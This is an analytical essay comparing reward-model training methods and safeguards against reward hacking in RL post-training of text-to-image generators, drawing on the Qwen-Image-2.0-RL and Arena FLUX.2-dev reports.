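Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, compared two ways of training a reward model. They fine-tuned the same vision-language architecture twice. One version learned from people's choices between two images, with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, $-\log\sigma\big(R(x_w,c)-R(x_l,c)\big)$. The other learned from ratings $y$ between 1 and 5, with the squared error

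$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{point}}=\big(R(x,c)-y\big)^2.$$

The model trained on ratings assigns a probability to each whole number from 1 to 5. Its score is the average of these numbers, weighted by their probabilities. If it assigns 10% to 3, 60% to 4 and 30% to 5, the image scores 4.2.

Unlike the squared error, the pairwise loss doesn't depend on the overall level of the scores. Suppose people rate two images for the same prompt 4 and 3, and a reward model scores them 2 and 1. The squared error is 4 for each image. The pairwise loss is 0.31, the same as if the model had scored them 4 and 3.

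Xu and colleagues trained a generator with each reward model and found that the reward model trained on ratings led to better visual quality, finer texture and fewer artefacts. Their explanation is that a rating records how good an image is on a calibrated scale, while a choice records only which image is better. They therefore used ratings for all the vision-language reward models in the final system.

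Both reward models score one image at a time, and both generators learned to maximise that score. The comparison is between the labels and losses used to train the reward models, so it does not show whether win rates are a better objective for the generator.

The explanation is also incomplete, because GRPO subtracts the mean score for each prompt. Knowing that a group of lighthouse pictures deserves 4 rather than 3 therefore can't help the generator directly. Ratings help only if they teach the reward model to more accurately rank the images for a single prompt and score the differences between them.

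Whether they do so depends on the data. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, analysed a related choice mathematically. They start from numerical ratings, and compare fitting the ratings themselves with fitting the differences between ratings for the same prompt. They write the average rating as

$$r(x,c)=f(x,c)+b(c),$$

where $f$ is the part a reward model can learn and $b$ is an offset that depends only on the prompt. Annotators might, for example, be generous to all portraits. Taking differences cancels the offset, but it also discards anything the model could have learned by comparing images across prompts. For linear models, Lee and colleagues conclude that neither method is always better.

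In a hypothetical dataset, sharper images earn higher ratings, and sharpness has a standard deviation of 1 between prompts but only 0.1 among the images for one prompt. If there are no offsets, a model that fits the ratings directly needs about a hundredth as much data to learn the effect of sharpness. But if portraits happen to be sharp and annotators rate portraits generously, the model's estimate of that effect will include some of their generosity.

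The differences in this theory keep the size of each gap, but the choices that Xu and colleagues collected do not, so the theory doesn't predict which of their two reward models should do better. It does weaken the idea that ratings are better simply because they contain more information.

### Did the comparison isolate the training method?

Xu and colleagues say that it did, because the images in both datasets came from the same pool of generators. But the prompts and criteria were different.

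The team derived the prompts for the ratings from high-quality portrait reference images. Annotators gave each image one rating for quality (lighting, colour and texture) and another for fidelity (correct structure and freedom from artefacts). Neither rating covers prompt matching. Annotators who chose between two images had to consider first whether each image matched its prompt, then structural distortions, then texture, and finally aesthetic appeal.

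The team argues that strong generators usually get the first two right, so most choices depended on texture and appeal. That may be true of most pairs, but the remaining pairs still trained one reward model to favour images that match the prompt. The team then compared the two generators on visual quality and artefacts, which the other reward model had learned to score.

The published evidence is a figure with images for three prompts: an autumn hillside, a lighthouse at dawn and a doctor in a clinic. Xu and colleagues give no human votes or benchmark scores for the two generators, no accuracy figures for the two reward models, and no sizes for the two datasets. A large difference in dataset size could explain the result by itself.

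A cleaner test would use a single set of ratings. Whenever two images for the same prompt had different ratings, the higher-rated one would be preferred, and a second reward model would learn from those pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. Any difference between the resulting generators would then come from how the reward models used the ratings.

### Safeguards in Qwen-Image-2.0-RL

The final text-to-image system has three reward models. One scores how well the image matches the prompt, another scores its lighting, texture and composition, and the third scores people, including whether they have the right number of fingers. The system normalises each reward separately within the group of images for a prompt and then adds them up:

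$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{R_{k,i}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

Here $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of reward $k$ in the group, and the weights $w_k$ add up to 1. The portrait reward has more weight for portrait prompts, and the reward for matching the prompt has more weight when the prompt asks for lettering.

Separate normalisation prevents a reward with a wide numerical range from drowning out the others. However, it also lets trivial differences in one reward cancel large differences in another. Take four images with these scores, and give each reward a weight of one half:

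| Image | Match with prompt | Aesthetics | Normalised match | Normalised aesthetics | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.90 | 5 | −1.34 | +1.34 | 0 |
| B | 4.91 | 4 | −0.45 | +0.45 | 0 |
| C | 4.92 | 3 | +0.45 | −0.45 | 0 |
| D | 4.93 | 2 | +1.34 | −1.34 | 0 |

Image A looks far better than image D and matches the prompt almost equally well, but the generator learns nothing from the group.

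The team also filters the prompts. Before training, the original generator makes a group of images for each prompt, and the team keeps the prompt only if the highest and lowest combined rewards are far enough apart. Xu and colleagues present this as a way to spend computation where the generator has room to improve. It also answers part of the complaint about tiny standard deviations. If the rewards of $G$ images span a range of $r$, their standard deviation is at least

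$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{2G}}.$$

With eight images and a range of at least 0.5, it can't be lower than 0.125.

The protection is incomplete. The filter runs once, on images from the untrained generator, so the gaps for a prompt may shrink later as the images become more alike. The filter would probably keep the prompt in the example above, because the aesthetic scores alone give the combined rewards a wide range. A biased reward model can also produce a wide range of rewards, for example when some images are much more saturated than others.

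Training on only some of the denoising steps had a more direct effect on reward hacking. Xu and colleagues generate images in 40 steps. When they trained on all 40, reward hacking set in quickly and the images degraded within a few iterations. They now train on a subset, mostly steps where the image is still largely noise. These steps determine the layout and overall structure, which they consider a more robust target. They say this slows exploitation of the reward, so hacking might still occur in a long enough run.

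The team also had trouble with classifier-free guidance, a standard technique in which the generator makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, then exaggerates the difference. When they used guidance both to generate the images and in the training loss, the images became incoherent. When they used no guidance, the rewards rose steadily, but the generator lost the ability to reproduce particular styles and celebrities' faces. This is also reward hacking, though a viewer might miss it in a single attractive picture. They finally chose to use guidance only to generate the images.

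Finally, Xu and colleagues merge two specialist models, the trained generator and a separately trained image editor. A fresh copy of the original model generates images and, at every step, learns to predict the same velocity as the specialist for that task. This stage uses no reward model, so the copy cannot exploit one further, but it can learn faults that the specialists already have.

### Results for the whole pipeline

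On Qwen-Image-Bench, the overall score rose from 55.23 to 57.84. An automatic judge trained on more than 130,000 human-labelled images gives the scores.

| Ability | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 52.29 | 54.39 | 2.10 |
| Aesthetics | 57.10 | 58.67 | 1.57 |
| Alignment with the prompt | 57.64 | 59.28 | 1.64 |
| Real-world fidelity | 47.54 | 51.83 | 4.29 |
| Creative generation | 58.22 | 64.94 | 6.72 |

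The system gained least in aesthetics and alignment, which had dedicated rewards, and most in creative generation, which had none. This is mildly reassuring, because a generator that had only learned to raise its reward scores would more likely show the opposite pattern.

Human votes also favoured the trained model. In an online arena where people choose between anonymous images, its Elo rating rose from 1115 to 1193. Elo ratings follow the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale. For a lead of $d$ points, the expected share of wins is

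$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}},$$

so a lead of 78 points means winning about 61% of the time.

These votes are good evidence that a generator can improve by maximising pointwise scores. But they measure the combined effect of the whole pipeline, including its three rewards, prompt filter, selected steps, guidance strategy and final merging. They are not evidence that training the reward model on ratings works better than training it on choices, because the team didn't test a version trained on choices in the same vote.

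### Arena's reward model

Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, instead trained their reward model on Arena users' votes between pairs of images from more than 100 generators. Filtering out careless voters and poor prompts left about 5 million pairs. The researchers started from Qwen3.6-27B, a vision-language model, and fitted a pointwise score to these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.

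During this training they randomly altered each image's brightness, contrast and saturation by up to 5% and added slight noise. A reward model can't rely on small differences in saturation if training keeps changing them. This should weaken a bias towards lurid colours, although a generator could still shift colours by much more than 5%.

Even with so many votes, the score was not safe to maximise alone, because a prettier picture can make up for a missing object in a single score. Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter successor to FLUX.1-dev, on the Arena reward alone and on PickScore alone. Both rewards kept rising, but the images soon stopped improving and then got worse. With the Arena reward, they still looked at least as good as the original generator's, but they left out more and more of what the prompt requested.

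### Checking for requested and unrequested content

Ban and colleagues therefore combined the preference score with checklists, as *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) had done. A language model breaks each prompt into yes-or-no questions in advance, about 18 on average, and a vision-language model answers them for every generated image. The reward is the share of questions answered "yes".

Some questions depend on others. One prompt asks for a colouring-book mandala with moons, tiny skulls, cassettes and keys. If the skulls are missing, the questions about whether they are tiny and whether they belong to the mandala also count as "no". The image would score 13 out of 16 if everything else were correct.

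A generator can exploit such a checklist by making every item unmistakable. One prompt was for toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, and a generator trained on preferences and this checklist added a solid wooden horse to the table. A second checklist therefore tests whether the image contains anything not requested in the prompt. It applies only to prompts that a language model classifies as strict, about 3,100 of the 10,000 training prompts. Extra details are acceptable for a looser prompt such as "Cat in red moccasins", which leaves the generator free to invent a background.

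### A penalty that cannot be earned back

After the first round of training, the researchers examined 205 failures and found two recurring kinds of reward hacking. The generator added unrequested, garbled text, and it made pictures look like photographs when the prompt specified another style, such as a storybook illustration.

They wrote one detector for garbled text and another for excessive realism. Garbled text is visible in a single image, but excessive realism is harder to judge that way, so a vision-language model compares the new image with one that the original generator made for the same prompt, judging the pair in both orders. Because the original generator's image comes from outside the group, this comparison can detect a drift shared by the whole group, which win rates would miss.

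If a detector finds a fault, the system removes any positive preference reward. With $z$ for the normalised preference score and $v=1$ for an image with a fault, the reward becomes

$$\bar z=z-v\,\max(z,0).$$

A faulty image with a score of +1.5 gets 0, and one with −0.8 keeps −0.8. Passing the test adds nothing to the reward, so training doesn't push the generator to satisfy the detector. Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred the model trained with this veto to the original FLUX.2-dev in 63.5% of comparisons, against 52.6% for a version in which passing added to the reward. With PickScore in place of the Arena reward, the figures were 57.1% with the veto and 41.9% for the alternative.

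The veto has a weakness that Ban and colleagues do not discuss. They normalise preference scores over the whole batch, which mixes different prompts, and Bradley–Terry training leaves each prompt with an arbitrary offset. Suppose the images for one prompt have an average normalised score of −1, and a faulty image scores −0.2. The veto does nothing, and the faulty image is still better than average for its prompt. For another prompt with an average of +1, a faulty image at +1.8 drops to 0, far below the average. The strength of the penalty depends partly on the offset, which people's votes do not determine. Normalising the preference score within each group before applying the veto would prevent this.

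### From rewards to updates

After the veto, the system adds the three normalised rewards with equal weights, subtracts the group's mean and divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Groups whose scores differ little therefore have little influence, unlike in Qwen-Image-2.0-RL.

The researchers then train with DiffusionNFT, a method that adds fresh noise to a finished image and doesn't need a record of the denoising steps that produced it. Let $v_{\text{old}}$ be the velocity predicted by the generator that made the image, and $v$ the velocity that would correctly denoise it. With the settings Ban and colleagues used, the loss for one image with advantage $A$ is lowest when the new prediction is

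$$v_{\text{old}}+\text{clip}\big(A/5,\,-1,\,1\big)\,(v-v_{\text{old}}).$$

An advantage of 1 moves the prediction a fifth of the way towards the image, and an advantage of −1 moves it the same distance away. This is score maximisation because the size of the score gaps still determines the strength of the update.

### What each reward adds

Ban and colleagues had two models compare images from each trained generator with images from the original FLUX.2-dev on 1,000 prompts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained generator won. The generator in the last row was made by averaging the weights of the two above it.

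| Rewards | Arena reward, judged by Gemini | Arena reward, judged by GPT-5.4 | PickScore, judged by Gemini | PickScore, judged by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7 | 41.7 | 46.1 | 51.7 |
| Preference and requested content | 58.9 | 55.7 | 57.7 | 53.7 |
| Also unrequested content | 64.2 | 56.1 | 58.1 | 61.1 |
| Also the vetoes | 63.5 | 56.7 | 57.1 | 58.5 |
| Average of the last two generators | 66.0 | 57.2 | 62.6 | 62.3 |

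Each figure has a margin of error of about 2.5 points and comes from the best of five checkpoints. That checkpoint was chosen on the same prompts used to calculate the figure, which makes every run look better than it is. Each recipe was run only once.

Adding the checklist for requested content gives the most consistent improvement, but it can't replace the preference score. A generator trained on the checklist alone won only about 37% of comparisons, and its images lost detail and style. An older recipe that mixed PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP, with occasional rewards for object accuracy and text, did even worse, winning 29% with Gemini as the judge.

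The case for the second checklist is weaker than the paper suggests. Ban and colleagues write that, with Gemini as the judge, the checklist added 7.1 points with the Arena reward and 4.9 with PickScore, but their table shows gains of 5.3 and 0.4. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, there was almost no gain with the Arena reward but a gain of 7.4 points with PickScore. On 791 prompts from another benchmark, the gain was 0.7 points. Limiting the checklist to strict prompts helped in all four comparisons, by 0.6 to 11.2 points.

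The vetoes didn't raise the overall win rate, but they led to more wins for clean text and for following the prompt, and fewer for composition. One of the two generators clearly lost to the original on 204 prompts and the other on 234, but only 92 of those prompts were the same, which probably explains why averaging their weights worked.

Training the reward model on more votes raised the win rate, but less than one might expect. With both checklists in place, the win rate was 53.7% with a reward model trained on 10,000 pairs, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with the full dataset. Even the 10,000-pair model did slightly better with the checklists than the full-dataset model did without them. For this generator, adding checks for what the preference score missed seems to have helped more than making that score more precise.

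The researchers also tried the recipe on Ideogram 4, a smaller generator that is especially good at rendering text. Training damaged that skill, so they added a reward for correct text to every run. Even with that reward, training on the preference score alone led to a win rate of 26.6%, as judged by Gemini. Both checklists together raised it to 55.3%.

### Votes from Arena's users

Ban and colleagues entered the trained generators on Arena's live leaderboard, where people voted without knowing which generator had made which image. FLUX.2-dev rose from 1133 to 1190 with the two checklists, and to 1202 after the weight averaging. The total gain of 69 points corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons with the original. The ratings have a margin of error of about 13 points, so the 12-point gain from weight averaging could be due to chance. Ideogram 4 rose from 1204 to 1223.5, which corresponds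 to winning about 53% of comparisons against the original.

These are live human judgements of new images, so they are much stronger evidence than another model's score. But they come from the same platform as the votes that trained the reward model, and the platform's users may have different tastes from other people.

Neither the Qwen team nor Arena trained a generator on win rates, so their results cannot show which objective is better. Ban and colleagues have made that comparison fairly easy to run by releasing 1,000 training prompts. With those prompts and the public PickScore model, their full recipe still won 61.5% of comparisons judged by Gemini. A researcher could convert the PickScore values of the 24 images in each group into win rates and leave the rest of the system unchanged. The conversion would need no extra model calls. It would also make the veto work the same way for every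 prompt, because the average win rate in every group is one half.
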